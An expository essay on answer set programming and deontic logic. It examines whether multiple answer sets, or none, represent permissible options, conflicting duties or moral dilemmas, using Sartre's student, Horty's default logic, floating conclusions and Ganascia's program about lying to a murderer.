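# Multiple answer sets as representations of moral dilemmas and permissible options

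## Answer sets, duties and moral dilemmas

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming. A programmer writes facts and if-then rules about a problem, and software called a solver finds the sets of statements that the rules justify. Each such set is an *answer set*, or *stable model*, and represents one complete and consistent solution. A program may have several answer sets, one, or none. Programmers mostly use answer set programming for search problems such as scheduling, planning and diagnosis, but some researchers have also used it to represent moral rules.

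If a timetable program has two answer sets, there are two workable timetables. Two answer sets are harder to interpret when the program contains the rules that bear on a moral choice. If the agent does one act in one answer set and a different act in the other, perhaps both acts are permissible, or perhaps she has a duty to do each and nothing settles which duty takes priority. A program with no answer set is also ambiguous. It may represent a genuine *moral dilemma*, a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two acts but cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. Or the programmer may have made a mistake. Telling these possibilities apart takes some logic and moral philosophy.

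### Rules and answer sets

A rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right:

```
p :- q, not r.
```

This means that p holds if q holds and r cannot be derived. The letters stand for *atoms*, simple statements that an answer set either contains or lacks. A rule with no conditions, such as `q.`, is a fact.

The word "not" here is *default negation*, which is weaker than *strong negation*. Strong negation is written `-r` and means that r is false. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner illustrate the difference in *Answer Set Programming* with John McCarthy's example of an agent at a railway crossing. If her rule is "walk if *not* train", she walks whenever she has no evidence of a train, even if she hasn't looked, but if it is "walk if *-train*", she walks only once she can establish that no train is coming. The writer of a moral program has to make the same choice about permission,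 since failing to derive that an act is forbidden is not the same as deriving that it is not forbidden.

Default negation also makes it possible for a program to have several answer sets. It makes the definition of an answer set circular, because what one may derive depends on what one cannot derive. Gelfond and Lifschitz solved this by guessing a set M of atoms and then checking it. To check M, one first deletes every rule that has "not x" among its conditions for some x in M, because the guess makes that condition false. One then deletes the remaining "not" conditions, because the guess makes them true. The resulting program is called the *reduct* with respect to M. It contains no "not", so one can start from its facts and apply its rules until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

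The smallest interesting program is an *even loop*, two rules each of which applies if the other does not:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

There are only four possible guesses.

| Guess M | Reduct | What the reduct yields | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | `p.` `q.` | {p, q} | no |
| {p} | `p.` | {p} | yes |
| {q} | `q.` | {q} | yes |
| {p, q} | no rules | {} | no |

The program has two answer sets, {p} and {q}. Eiter and colleagues use a loop of this shape to express that a man is either single or a husband, and treat the two answer sets as possible worlds that fit the program. They also treat answer sets as solutions to a problem. In a moral case, the first reading suggests that one doesn't know which option is right, while the second suggests that either is acceptable.

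*ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), the language standard for solvers, defines the reduct differently. It keeps intact every rule whose conditions are all true in M and requires that no proper subset of M satisfy those rules. Both definitions give the same answer sets for every program shown here.

An *odd loop* behaves quite unlike an even one.

```
p :- not p.
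```

The program `p :- not p.` has no answer set. If the guess is {}, the reduct is the fact `p.`, which yields {p}. If the guess is {p}, the reduct is empty and yields {}. Neither guess matches what its reduct yields. Adding this rule to any program that doesn't mention p leaves that program with no answer sets either. The rule is harmless only where some other rule derives p.

Programmers use this in *strict constraints*, which are rules with no conclusion. A strict constraint discards every answer set in which all its conditions hold. Eiter and colleagues show that `:- body.` is shorthand for an odd loop that becomes active only when the body is true, which they call a "killing clause". A contradiction also rules out answer sets. If the rules derive both `a` and `-a`, there is no answer set, although Eiter and colleagues remark that this inconsistency is of a different quality from the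 one that default negation causes.

Now for a choice between two acts:

```
1 {do(a); do(b)} 1.
```

The braces allow any selection from the acts inside them, and the two 1s set both the minimum and the maximum at one. *CNL2ASP* (2023), a paper on translating restricted English into such programs, explains the bounded rule as a free choice plus a constraint that excludes every selection whose size is not one. Two of the four selections (neither act, a alone, b alone, both) meet this constraint, so the answer sets are {do(a)} and {do(b)}. Adding the strict constraint `:- do(b).` leaves only {do(a)}. Adding `:- do(a).` as well leaves no answer set, because the choice rule requires one act and the constraints exclude both.

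A program with several answer sets has two kinds of consequence. A statement is a *brave consequence* if it holds in at least one answer set, and a *cautious consequence* if it holds in all of them. With the choice rule alone, do(a) and do(b) are each brave consequences but neither is cautious, while "do(a) or do(b)" is cautious because it holds in both answer sets. Adding the constraint against b makes do(a) a cautious consequence. Adding the constraint against a as well leaves no answer sets. As Calimeri and colleagues note, every query is then true, since there is no answer set in which it fails. So do(a) and do(b) are both cautious consequences of a program that rules out both.

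The number of answer sets is also more delicate than it looks. Eiter and colleagues give this program:

```
b :- not c.
c :- not b.
a :- not a.
a :- b.
```

The first two rules allow a choice between b and c. Only b supports a, so the odd loop on a eliminates the c option, and the single answer set is {a, b}. If we add `a.` as a fact, the odd loop no longer eliminates c, and {a, c} becomes a second answer set. The original program already yielded a, so anyone who reads two answer sets as two permissible acts must accept that adding a conclusion already reached can make a new act permissible.

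### Weak constraints

A strict constraint rejects an answer set outright. A *weak constraint* permits a violation at a price:

```
:~ do(a). [1@2]
```

Here the weight is 1 and the priority level is 2. In the plain version of the definition, which *Computing LPMLN Using ASP and MLN Solvers* (2017) sets out, the cost of an answer set I at a level l is the sum of the weights of the weak constraints at that level that I violates:

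$$C_l(I) = \sum_{\text{violated at level } l} w$$

An answer set J *dominates* I if there is some level l at which $C_l(J) < C_l(I)$, while $C_k(J) = C_k(I)$ at every higher level k. An answer set is *optimal* if no other answer set dominates it. Comparison therefore starts at the highest level and moves down only to break ties, so any difference at a higher level outweighs every difference below it. This is called a *lexical ranking* because dictionaries order words in the same way.

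Take the choice rule again and add two prices:

```
1 {do(a); do(b)} 1.
:~ do(a). [1@2]
:~ do(b). [100@1]
```

If doing a has a penalty of 1 at level 2 and doing b has a penalty of 100 at level 1, the optimal answer set is {do(b)}, because level 2 is compared first. If both penalties are at level 1, {do(a)} is optimal. Weights within a level trade off against each other, but no weight at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one. If the two penalties are equal and at the same level, both answer sets are optimal, so ranking does not guarantee a single answer. If strict constraints have left no answer set, weak constraints have nothing to rank.

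Solvers differ in notation. DLV uses `[w:l]`, while clingo follows the standard and uses `[w@l]`. In clingo, `#minimize {1@2 : do(a)}.` is equivalent to the weak constraint at the start of this discussion. *Multi-Criteria Optimization in Answer Set Programming* (2011) uses an older form of the `#minimize` statement, with square brackets. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026), which describes a recent solver, still uses the standard's syntax and the same notion of an optimal answer set.

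The way a weak constraint counts identical violations can change a moral verdict. In the standard, each violation contributes a *tuple* of the weight, the level and any further terms in the brackets, and identical tuples count once. Suppose act a harms two people, Ann and Bob, and the programmer writes `:~ do(X), harms(X,Y). [5@1]`, where X stands for any act and Y for any person. The cost of doing a is 5, as if it harmed one person. With `[5@1,Y]`, each victim gets a separate tuple and the cost is 10. Potassco's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the same rule for clingo. Eiter and colleagues, however, describe DLV as adding up the costs of all violated instances, which would seem to give 10 even with `[5@1]`.

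### Obligation, permission and conflict

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use weak constraints of this kind to encode duties, with the more important duty at the higher level. To judge such an encoding one needs the vocabulary of *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, starts from "it is obligatory that A", written OA. The other notions follow by definition:

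- A is *forbidden* if not doing A is obligatory: O¬A.
- A is *permitted* if A is not forbidden: ¬O¬A.
- A is *optional*, or *merely permitted*, if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden: ¬OA and ¬O¬A.

An obligatory act therefore counts as permitted, so "permitted" alone is ambiguous. A fourth status, the *supererogatory*, applies to acts that are better than duty requires but not wrong to omit. Standard deontic logic cannot express this status because its operators O, P and F do not compare how good acts are.

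Standard deontic logic has an axiom that obligations never conflict (OA → ¬O¬A). If an act is obligatory, refraining from it is not. In the usual semantics, A is obligatory if it holds in all ideal worlds, the possible worlds in which everyone does as they should. The axiom then amounts to requiring that at least one ideal world exists.

Answer sets can play much the same role as ideal worlds, with "obligatory" becoming "cautious consequence" and "permitted" becoming "brave consequence". Hatschka and colleagues point out that two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory in standard deontic logic, a failure known as deontic explosion. For much the same reason, every statement is a cautious consequence of a program with no answer set.

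Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether obligations really conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* contrasts two cases. In Plato's *Republic*, someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. Returning it would keep a promise but endanger people, and nearly everyone agrees that preventing harm comes first. One duty overrides the other, so there is a conflict but no dilemma. Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, is a harder case because neither duty obviously overrides the other.

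Two incompatible duties are not by themselves a logical contradiction. A contradiction would require both "she ought to do A" and "it is not the case that she ought to do A", and nobody has asserted the second. Deriving one takes two further principles. The first is "ought implies can": an agent who ought to do something is able to do it. The second is *agglomeration*: an agent who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. If C stands for "the agent can", the derivation runs as follows.

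1. OA (one duty).
2. OB (the other duty).
3. ¬C(A and B) (she cannot do both).
4. O(A and B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
5. C(A and B), from 4 by "ought implies can".

Line 5 contradicts line 3, so anyone who accepts the argument's form must give up one of the two duties, agglomeration, or "ought implies can".

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant holds that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Two *grounds* of obligation can conflict, but only the stronger ground binds, so an agent never has two duties that she cannot both fulfil. Mill and Ross also assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for dilemmas. This assumption is attractive because a theory that requires two incompatible acts is a poor practical guide.

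Bernard Williams (1965) rejects agglomeration. On his view, Sartre's student may really have both a duty to stay and a duty to leave, but it does not follow that he ought to do both, which is impossible. Fives (2024) finds the same point in Williams's later work, where Williams argues that modern moral philosophers can deny that Agamemnon has both a duty to sacrifice his daughter and a duty not to only by adding agglomeration to "ought implies can". Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of conflict but finds it too crude to reject agglomeration everywhere. Someone who ought to phone her mother and ought to pay her rent surely ought to do both. Beirlaen instead makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can". Lemmon (1962) and Trigg (1971) took the remaining option and treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can".

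Ruth Marcus (1980) objects to the assumption that rules which generate dilemmas must be inconsistent. She calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey them all. If two promises clash because a train is cancelled, the person could have kept both had the train run, so the conflict comes from the circumstances and not from the rule "keep your promises". Similarly, the same rules in a logic program may have an answer set with one collection of facts and none with another. Her critics reply that this doesn't help a defence lawyer who owes her client confidentiality and owes the court candour about the client's perjury, since she can't fulfil both duties, even if she could have done so had there been no perjury.

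Rejecting agglomeration may not be enough, however, because a second derivation doesn't use it. Doing B rules out doing A, and if B is obligatory, then whatever B necessarily brings with it is plausibly obligatory too. So not doing A is obligatory (O¬A), which together with OA violates the axiom that obligations never conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles in this derivation have the better claim to be conceptual truths, and defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the step from B to its consequences.

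A programmer can include or omit these principles as rules, and the choice affects the number of answer sets. A program that contains only the facts `ought(a).` and `ought(b).` has one answer set, which contains both duties, even if a separate constraint forbids doing both acts. If the programmer adds a constraint that two incompatible acts cannot both be obligatory, the program has no answer set. The result therefore depends as much on whether the programmer sides with Williams or Kant as on the agent's predicament.

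Defenders of dilemmas also appeal to guilt. They argue that whatever Sartre's student does, he will fittingly feel remorse, and since remorse is fitting only if one has done wrong, he does wrong either way. Williams and Marcus are the best-known proponents of this argument. The usual reply is that the fitting emotion may be regret, which requires no wrongdoing, and that anyone who insists on remorse is assuming the dilemma they set out to prove. I see no way to settle this by looking at the emotions alone.

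The hardest case for those who deny dilemmas comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Ranking duties doesn't help, because she has the same duty to each child. Michael Zimmerman (1996) and others answer that she has a *disjunctive* duty to save one child or the other, which either choice satisfies. The choice rule with two acts represents this duty, since "do(a) or do(b)" is a cautious consequence and neither act alone is. But someone who thinks that Sophie fails one child whatever she does might write the same two answer sets.

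### Three readings of the count

The *options* reading treats several answer sets as several permissible acts. An act is then obligatory if it occurs in every answer set, optional if it occurs in some but not all, and forbidden if it occurs in none. The reading fails if an act that the agent may do occurs in no answer set, or if an act that she may not do occurs in at least one.

On the *conflict* reading, several answer sets mean that duties clash and that nothing in the program settles the clash. Each answer set contains the consequences of honouring one duty at the expense of another. A free choice between two harmless acts also produces two answer sets, so this reading needs evidence inside the sets, such as a duty that appears in one set but not another.

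On the *dilemma* reading, a program with no answer set represents a situation in which the agent cannot satisfy all her moral requirements. This reading holds only if those requirements, rather than an unintended odd loop or a badly written rule, eliminate the answer sets, and if no program with an answer set represents a genuine dilemma.

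## Sartre's student: two conflicting duties as two sets of conclusions

The idea that conflicting duties yield several sets of conclusions is older than answer set programming. In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued against standard deontic logic's assumption that moral dilemmas are impossible and briefly sketched an alternative. In 1994 the philosopher John Horty connected this sketch with *default logic*, which Raymond Reiter had devised in 1980 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Horty turned each duty into a default rule, so that conflicting duties produce several *extensions*, default logic's counterpart of answer sets.

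Sartre's student is a natural test case. He lived in occupied France with his mother, who had lost her other son in the war. He could leave to join the Free French or stay and care for her, but he couldn't do both.

### Oughts as default rules

Van Fraassen starts from a list of imperatives that are in force. He gives each possible outcome a score, which is not a number but the set of imperatives that the outcome fulfils. An agent ought to bring about A if some outcome with A has a score that is not contained in the score of any outcome without A:

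$$OA \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } A \text{ has } score(w) \not\subseteq score(v) \text{ for every } v \text{ without } A$$

The student has two imperatives, "join" and "stay", and three possible outcomes. Joining scores {join}, staying scores {stay}, and doing neither scores the empty set. He ought to join, because neither outcome in which he doesn't join has a score that contains {join}. By the same reasoning, he ought to stay. He also ought *not* to join, because the score for joining does not contain {stay}. But he has no duty to do both, since there is no outcome in which he does both.

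Default logic gives the same result in a different way. A default rule has the form "prerequisite : justification / conclusion". If the prerequisite is established and nothing contradicts the justification, one may add the conclusion. An extension is the result of applying such rules until no more apply, together with everything that follows logically. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default rule supports the conclusion that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another supports the opposite because he was a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two extensions.

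Let J mean that the student joins and S that he stays. The only fact is that he can't do both, ¬(J ∧ S). Each duty becomes a default with no prerequisite, so he is to join unless something rules that out, and likewise for staying. One extension contains J and therefore ¬S, and the other contains S and therefore ¬J.

Horty showed that van Fraassen's "ought A" holds exactly when A belongs to at least one extension of a default theory built in this way. Horty (2002) repeats this result in a footnote to *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, where he argues that the same policy works badly for beliefs. Someone who believes whatever appears in some extension will believe that Nixon is a pacifist and also that he isn't, though not the conjunction of the two. Prefixing each belief with "there is good reason to believe that" removes the oddity but doesn't settle whether to believe that Nixon is a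 pacifist. Horty restricts this objection to belief and notes that interpretations involving duty are different. Still, a student who learns that he ought to join and ought to stay has much the same problem, since he doesn't know what to do.

### The credulous and sceptical readings

Logicians call a policy *credulous* if it accepts whatever holds in some extension, and *sceptical* if it accepts only what holds in every extension. The conclusions these policies accept correspond to the brave and cautious consequences of answer set programming. In 2003 Horty presented the two policies as rival accounts of what an agent ought to do. The credulous account allows conflicting oughts, while the sceptical account replaces them with a disjunctive ought, so philosophers also call it the disjunctive account.

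| Does the student have a duty... | Credulous | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| to join? | yes | no |
| to stay? | yes | no |
| not to join? | yes | no |
| to join and stay? | no | no |
| to join or stay? | yes | yes |

The credulous reading keeps both duties that make the student's situation painful. It also avoids deontic explosion, because no extension contains a contradiction from which everything would follow. But it gives up the axiom that obligations never conflict, since the student both ought to join and ought not to join. It also leaves him no permissible act, since joining and staying are both forbidden and doing neither breaches both duties.

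Williams would welcome the loss of the ought to do both, because he rejects agglomeration. The credulous reading doesn't reject it everywhere, so it avoids Beirlaen's worry about Williams. Horty's example is a conscript who ought either to fight or to do alternative service, and who ought not to fight. These two duties are compatible, so they belong to the same extension, and together they imply that he ought to do alternative service. A logic that dropped agglomeration entirely could not draw this conclusion.

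In this logic, if the student ought to join, then he ought to join or burn the house down, because an extension contains every logical consequence of its members. This is harmless while the disjunction is only a consequence, but suppose someone adds it as a default. The extension in which the student stays must then satisfy it too, and since he doesn't join there, he burns the house down. So on the credulous reading he ought to burn the house down. Adding a duty that the theory already implied has created a new, absurd one, much as adding the fact `a.` to a program that already yielded `a` gave that program a second answer set.

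On the sceptical reading, unlike the credulous one, the student's oughts are consistent, they agglomerate, and he can always fulfil all of them together. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's 2012 book of that title, describes this approach as one that yields oughts free of moral conflicts. But the student then has no duty to his mother in particular, so if he joins, he has done everything he ought to have done.

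People who believe in real dilemmas find that hard to accept. They argue that he has a duty to his mother that nothing overrides, so he wrongs her by leaving. A defender of the disjunctive account can accept that nothing overrides it and still deny that he wrongs her. On this view a default expresses only a reason for acting, or what Ross called a *prima facie* duty, and a reason opposed by an equally strong one isn't binding merely because it isn't overridden. The two reasons together bind the student to act on one of them, so he may not ignore both. The default about his mother remains in the theory after he leaves, so he has something to regret even though he did nothing wrong.

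This answer shows that the disjunctive account is coherent, but it doesn't refute the credulous account. Both accounts start from the same defaults and produce the same extensions. They disagree over whether support in one extension is enough for an ought, and default logic doesn't settle that question. Someone who thinks that an undefeated reason always binds will find the disjunctive account too lenient, while someone who thinks that an ought must be able to guide action will find the credulous account useless.

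### The student as a logic program

The defaults translate directly into rules with default negation:

```
join :- not -join.
-join :- stay.
stay :- not -stay.
-stay :- join.
```

The student joins unless there is a derivation that he doesn't, and the same goes for staying. The other two rules make each act exclude the other. To find the answer sets, we only need to consider whether a guess contains `-join` and whether it contains `-stay`, because "not" applies only to these two literals.

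| Guess contains | Defaults that become facts | What the reduct yields | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither `-join` nor `-stay` | `join.` `stay.` | join, stay, -join, -stay | no, contradictory |
| only `-join` | `stay.` | stay, -join | yes |
| only `-stay` | `join.` | join, -stay | yes |
| both | none | nothing | no |

The program therefore has exactly two answer sets, {join, -stay} and {stay, -join}. All four literals are brave consequences, but none is a cautious consequence because the two sets have no literal in common.

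This is where the translation departs from default logic. An extension contains every logical consequence of its members, so "join or stay" belongs to both extensions automatically. An answer set contains only literals, and a solver that computes cautious consequences by intersecting answer sets will return nothing at all for this program. A programmer who wants the disjunctive duty to appear has to give it a name:

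```
join_or_stay :- join.
join_or_stay :- stay.
```

Both answer sets now contain `join_or_stay`, which is the program's only cautious consequence. Without these two rules, a user who looks only at the solver's output would conclude that the student owes nothing.

### A free choice with the same answer sets

Now suppose that nobody has any duty in the matter, and that the student may do either as he likes:

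```
1 {join; stay} 1.
```

The answer sets are {join} and {stay}, with the same action atoms as before. The literals `-join` and `-stay` don't distinguish the two programs either. If the programmer adds `-join :- stay.` and `-stay :- join.` to the choice rule, as is natural when the acts exclude each other, the answer sets become {join, -stay} and {stay, -join}, which are identical to those of the default program.

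The same pair of answer sets can represent a tragic conflict or a free option. The terminology adds to the ambiguity, because a brave consequence is something the agent *may* do on the options reading but *ought* to do on Horty's credulous reading. Sartre's advice doesn't help a programmer decide between these readings, because he told the student that he was free and should choose, which sounds more like the choice rule than like two duties.

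The difference appears if the circumstances change. Suppose that the mother moves to London, where the Free French have their headquarters, so that her son can serve and still look after her. The programmer deletes the two rules that make the acts exclusive. The default program is then `join :- not -join.` and `stay :- not -stay.`, and its single answer set is {join, stay}, so he does both. The choice rule still has two answer sets, with one act in each. Even if the programmer removes the upper limit and writes `1 {join; stay}.`, he does both in only one of the three answer sets. Once the acts are compatible, both duties bind him, whereas an option still leaves him a choice. This comparison is close to Marcus's idea that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey them all in some possible world. But it requires changing the program, and can't be made from the original program's answer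 sets alone.

One can also put the difference inside the answer sets by recording duties separately from acts:

```
ought(join).
ought(stay).
1 {do(join); do(stay)} 1.
violated(X) :- ought(X), not do(X).
```

Both answer sets contain the two `ought` facts. The one with `do(join)` also contains `violated(stay)`, and the one with `do(stay)` contains `violated(join)`. Deleting the first two lines removes the violations and leaves a free choice. This encoding is clearer, but it doesn't show that the student has both duties. The programmer decided that and supplied the two `ought` facts, which someone who prefers the disjunctive account would leave out.

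### Does a disjunctive duty follow from conflicting reasons?

The atom `join_or_stay` holds in both answer sets, but for incompatible reasons, since the student joins in one and stays in the other. Logicians call a statement supported this way a *floating conclusion*, a term from David Makinson and Karl Schlechta. Logicians disagree about whether a sceptical reasoner should accept floating conclusions, and the disjunctive account depends on the answer.

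Matthew Ginsberg extends the Nixon example to illustrate a floating conclusion. Nixon is presumably a dove because he is a Quaker, and presumably a hawk because he is a Republican. Ginsberg thought it obvious that if hawks and doves are both politically extreme, Nixon must be extreme too. Horty distinguishes two ways of being sceptical. One is to accept only the *arguments* that belong to every extension, in which case nothing follows about Nixon's politics. The other is to accept every *conclusion* that all the extensions support, even by different arguments, in which case Nixon is extreme.

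Horty challenges the second policy with the case of a man whose dying parents each have half a million dollars. The man wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits half a million within six weeks. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable. Each letter implies that the man will inherit half a million dollars, but the letters contradict each other about which parent it will come from. Horty questions whether the man should believe that he will inherit the money at all.

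Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, collected ten such examples, some from the literature and some new, and sorted them by whether the floating conclusion seems acceptable. In one acceptable case, a man has a Norwegian name but was born in the Netherlands, and either nationality suggests that he likes ice-skating. But when one witness testifies that Peter killed the victim with a knife and another that he did it with a gun, it seems rash to conclude that Peter is the killer. They place Nixon's extremism among the rejected conclusions, contrary to Ginsberg. They based this sorting on informally asking people around them, mostly academics, and ran no proper study.

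They then tested five explanations of the pattern. Prakken had earlier suggested that the rejected cases contain a hidden default, for example that witnesses who contradict each other lose their credibility, and that this default defeats both arguments, so no floating conclusion follows. The three think that this fits many of the cases but leaves open why some examples seem to have a hidden default and others don't. They propose accepting floating conclusions by default and rejecting them for either of two reasons. First, there may be a plausible compromise between the conflicting claims from which the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, Nixon's Quaker and Republican sides may balance out and leave him a moderate. Second, the conflict may discredit the sources, as it does with the murder witnesses and the siblings. In both situations, the two conflicting claims may both be false.

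Another of the five explanations, proposed by Broersen, is that conflicting beliefs cancel each other out because beliefs aim to describe the world, while conflicting desires don't because desires aim to change it. For example, if a student wants to study in Amsterdam, where her boyfriend is, and also in Utrecht, where her best friend is, and housing is hard to find in both cities, she can safely expect trouble with housing. If this explanation were right, it would support the disjunctive account, since duties resemble desires in this respect. But Schuster and colleagues find counterexamples to both claims. The ice-skating conclusion is acceptable although only beliefs are involved. And if a woman wants to live in College Park near her spouse and also in Alexandria near her work, we shouldn't conclude that she will live in either city, because she may settle for Washington, which lies between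 them.

Sartre's example does reasonably well on these tests. One of the student's duties comes from his family and the other from his country, and the conflict between them gives no reason to distrust either. A compromise is harder to rule out. If he could work for the resistance near home, he might partly serve both causes without strictly joining or staying, and "join or stay" would no longer seem to state his duty correctly. The disjunctive duty is therefore only as good as the programmer's list of acts. But rejecting floating conclusions altogether would be worse. No argument belongs to both of his extensions, so he would have no duty at all and could abandon both his mother and his country without fault. Few people on either side of the debate about dilemmas would accept that.

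Intuition alone may not settle practical questions. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom the police find with stolen jewellery. Either he stole it or he knowingly bought stolen goods, and both are crimes in Germany and the Netherlands. German courts may convict him of the lesser offence, while Dutch courts may convict him only if the evidence shows which offence he committed. Whether the floating conclusion "he is punishable" holds depends on the legal system, and a moral code may similarly need an explicit rule about what follows when its duties conflict.

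### Responsibility and the presence of a choice

Having more than one extension might also matter for blame. Broersen, Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen (2016), in *Arguments, responsibilities and moral dilemmas in abductive default logic*, start from the principle that an agent can be morally responsible for choosing something only if she could have chosen differently. In default logic, this means that an agent who reasons her way to an extension containing φ can be responsible for φ only if another extension doesn't contain it. If there is only one extension, the rules determine every conclusion, and responsibility lies with whoever made them.

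Broersen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops at a red light. As a result, a truck crashes into it from behind and kills the passenger. If the car only follows the traffic rule, most people would hesitate to say that anyone chose the passenger's death. If it also has an algorithm that flags the situation as a choice between obeying the rule and saving the passenger, the same stop looks like a decision to kill. They don't claim that the car is a moral agent, because they treat choice as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

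Nor are several extensions sufficient, which is the difficulty that they find in their own condition. A version of their central example in answer set programming looks like this:

```
a :- not -a.
-a :- not a.
b :- a, not -b.
-b :- -a, not b.
```

The answer sets are {a, b} and {-a, -b}. Since b holds in one and not in the other, the condition allows the agent to be responsible for b. But she chooses only between a and -a, and a rule then settles whether b or -b holds. The paper compares this to a young woman who enlists in the army and later kills someone on a superior's orders. Enlisting was one choice and killing would be another, but a definition based only on final outcomes can't show whether she ever faced the second. The paper criticises Horty's earlier work on this ground, because it treats every moral conflict between extensions as a dilemma.

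To fix this, they record the order in which the agent applies her defaults. A step counts as a moral choice if a rival line of reasoning conflicts with it and nothing she has already accepted has settled that conflict. She is responsible for the conclusions of the defaults she applies at these steps, but not for what other defaults add afterwards. They prove that a *normal* default theory, in which each rule's justification is the same as its conclusion, has extensions with different contents exactly when it has at least one moral choice. In other theories, a rival line of reasoning may not lead to an extension. For example, the rules for a and b conflict in the program `a :- not -a. b :- not a.`, but its only answer set is {a}, so an agent who follows the rules can't choose b.

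Sartre's student has two normal defaults, and his one choice is between them. If he applies the default for joining, he is responsible for joining. He then leaves his mother, because he can't do both, but leaving her is not the conclusion of any default he applied. So, taken literally, the definition doesn't make him responsible for leaving her, which is what he would feel guilty about. Broersen and colleagues allow that an agent who foresees a consequence may be responsible for it in a different sense, and the student certainly foresees this one. Their formal system leaves out what agents know, so it can't represent that sense.

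This refinement does not remove the ambiguity between dilemmas and options either. Broersen and colleagues use "dilemma" more broadly than moral philosophers do, counting every moral choice in a normal default theory as one. If a programmer encodes tea and coffee as two exclusive defaults, the choice between them has the same structure as the student's. Broersen and colleagues can call such a choice moral only because they assume that the defaults are moral rules.

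## Lying to a murderer: a program that cannot choose between two acts

The program for Sartre's student has two answer sets because the programmer wrote two conflicting duties into it. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist, got a similar result without writing in a duty to do either act. His program lists what each act leads to and which things are bad, and the two answer sets come from the rules that compare the consequences.

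The example comes from a dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant argued in 1796 that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would be absurd, since a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding has no right to a true answer. Kant replied in 1797 that the duty has no exceptions, and that liars are answerable for the harm that follows because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether their words turn out to be true. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) sets the example in occupied France, where someone who has hidden a friend from the Gestapo has to say where the friend is. The truth will lead to the friend's murder, and the only other answer is a lie. The program calls the person who hid the friend "I", but "the host" is clearer here.

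### Rules for the least unjust act

Ganascia takes Aristotle's ethics to require that we look at all the available acts and choose the least unjust. He judges each act by its worst consequence. With shorter names, and without the arguments for persons and goals, the central rules are these:

```
act(A)    :- answer(A), not unjust(A).
just(A)   :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
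unjust(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

`worst(A,C)` means that C is the worst consequence of A. The second rule makes A just if some act B has a worse outcome than A, unless A is unjust. The third rule is its mirror image. The first rule makes the host give every answer that isn't unjust.

Three more rules limit what the host can do:

```
:- act(A), act(B), A != B.
answered :- act(A).
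:- not answered.
```

He must give exactly one answer. Ganascia calls the `answered` predicate `obliged`, which is misleading because the predicate records that a person has answered and has nothing to do with duty.

That leaves the values:

```
thing(truth; lie; murder).
worse(lie,X)    :- thing(X), not better(lie,X).
worse(murder,X) :- thing(X), not better(murder,X).
better(X,X)     :- thing(X).
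```

Under the program's rules, lying is worse than anything it isn't known to be better than, and so is murder. The last rule only stops a thing from being worse than itself. Ganascia reports that half of the answer sets contain the truthful answer and half contain the lie, and that the framework offers no way to choose between them.

### Where the two halves come from

Nothing in the program makes a lie better than a murder or a murder better than a lie, so both `worse(lie,murder)` and `worse(murder,lie)` hold. Each act is then worse than the other, which no sensible ranking would allow.

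The program next finds the worst consequence of each act. Every act counts as a consequence of itself, so telling the truth has two consequences, the telling and the murder, and the murder is worse. The worst consequence of lying is the lie itself.

Now compare the two answers. The truth can be just, because the lie is worse than murder, and it can be unjust, because murder is worse than the lie. The same two comparisons support both verdicts on the lie. Once we drop the conditions that are already settled, four rules remain:

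```
just(truth)   :- not unjust(truth).
unjust(truth) :- not just(truth).
just(lie)     :- not unjust(lie).
unjust(lie)   :- not just(lie).
```

These are two even loops that don't affect each other, so there are four combinations.

| Truth | Lie | Answers the host gives | Outcome | The verdict in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just | unjust | truth | answer set | he must tell the truth |
| unjust | just | lie | answer set | he must lie |
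| just | just | truth and lie | removed by the ban on two acts | either answer is allowed |
| unjust | unjust | none | removed by the demand for an answer | both answers are wrong |

We can check the first row by assuming that the truth is just, the lie is unjust and the host tells the truth. The reduct then omits the rules for `unjust(truth)`, `just(lie)` and `act(lie)`. The remaining rules derive exactly what we assumed, and no constraint eliminates it. The second row works the same way with the truth and the lie swapped.

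The program eliminates the two rows that correspond to the disputed readings, the one where both answers are just and the host may give either, and the one where both are unjust and he is in a dilemma. In each of the two remaining answer sets, exactly one answer is just, but which one differs between the sets. So it is a mistake to infer from the pair either that the host may do as he likes or that he can't avoid doing wrong.

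The two constraints describe practical limits, and none of this reflects a moral view about options or dilemmas. But the first rule makes the host give every answer that isn't unjust, so limits on what he can do also limit what can be right. If both answers were just, he would have to give both.

Ganascia's program gives an odd result when the choice is harmless. Suppose a guest asks the host what he would like to drink, and the host can say tea or coffee. Neither answer is worse than anything, so neither is unjust, and the first rule requires him to say both. But the program doesn't allow two acts at once, so it has no answer set, whereas it has two when the host's values conflict.

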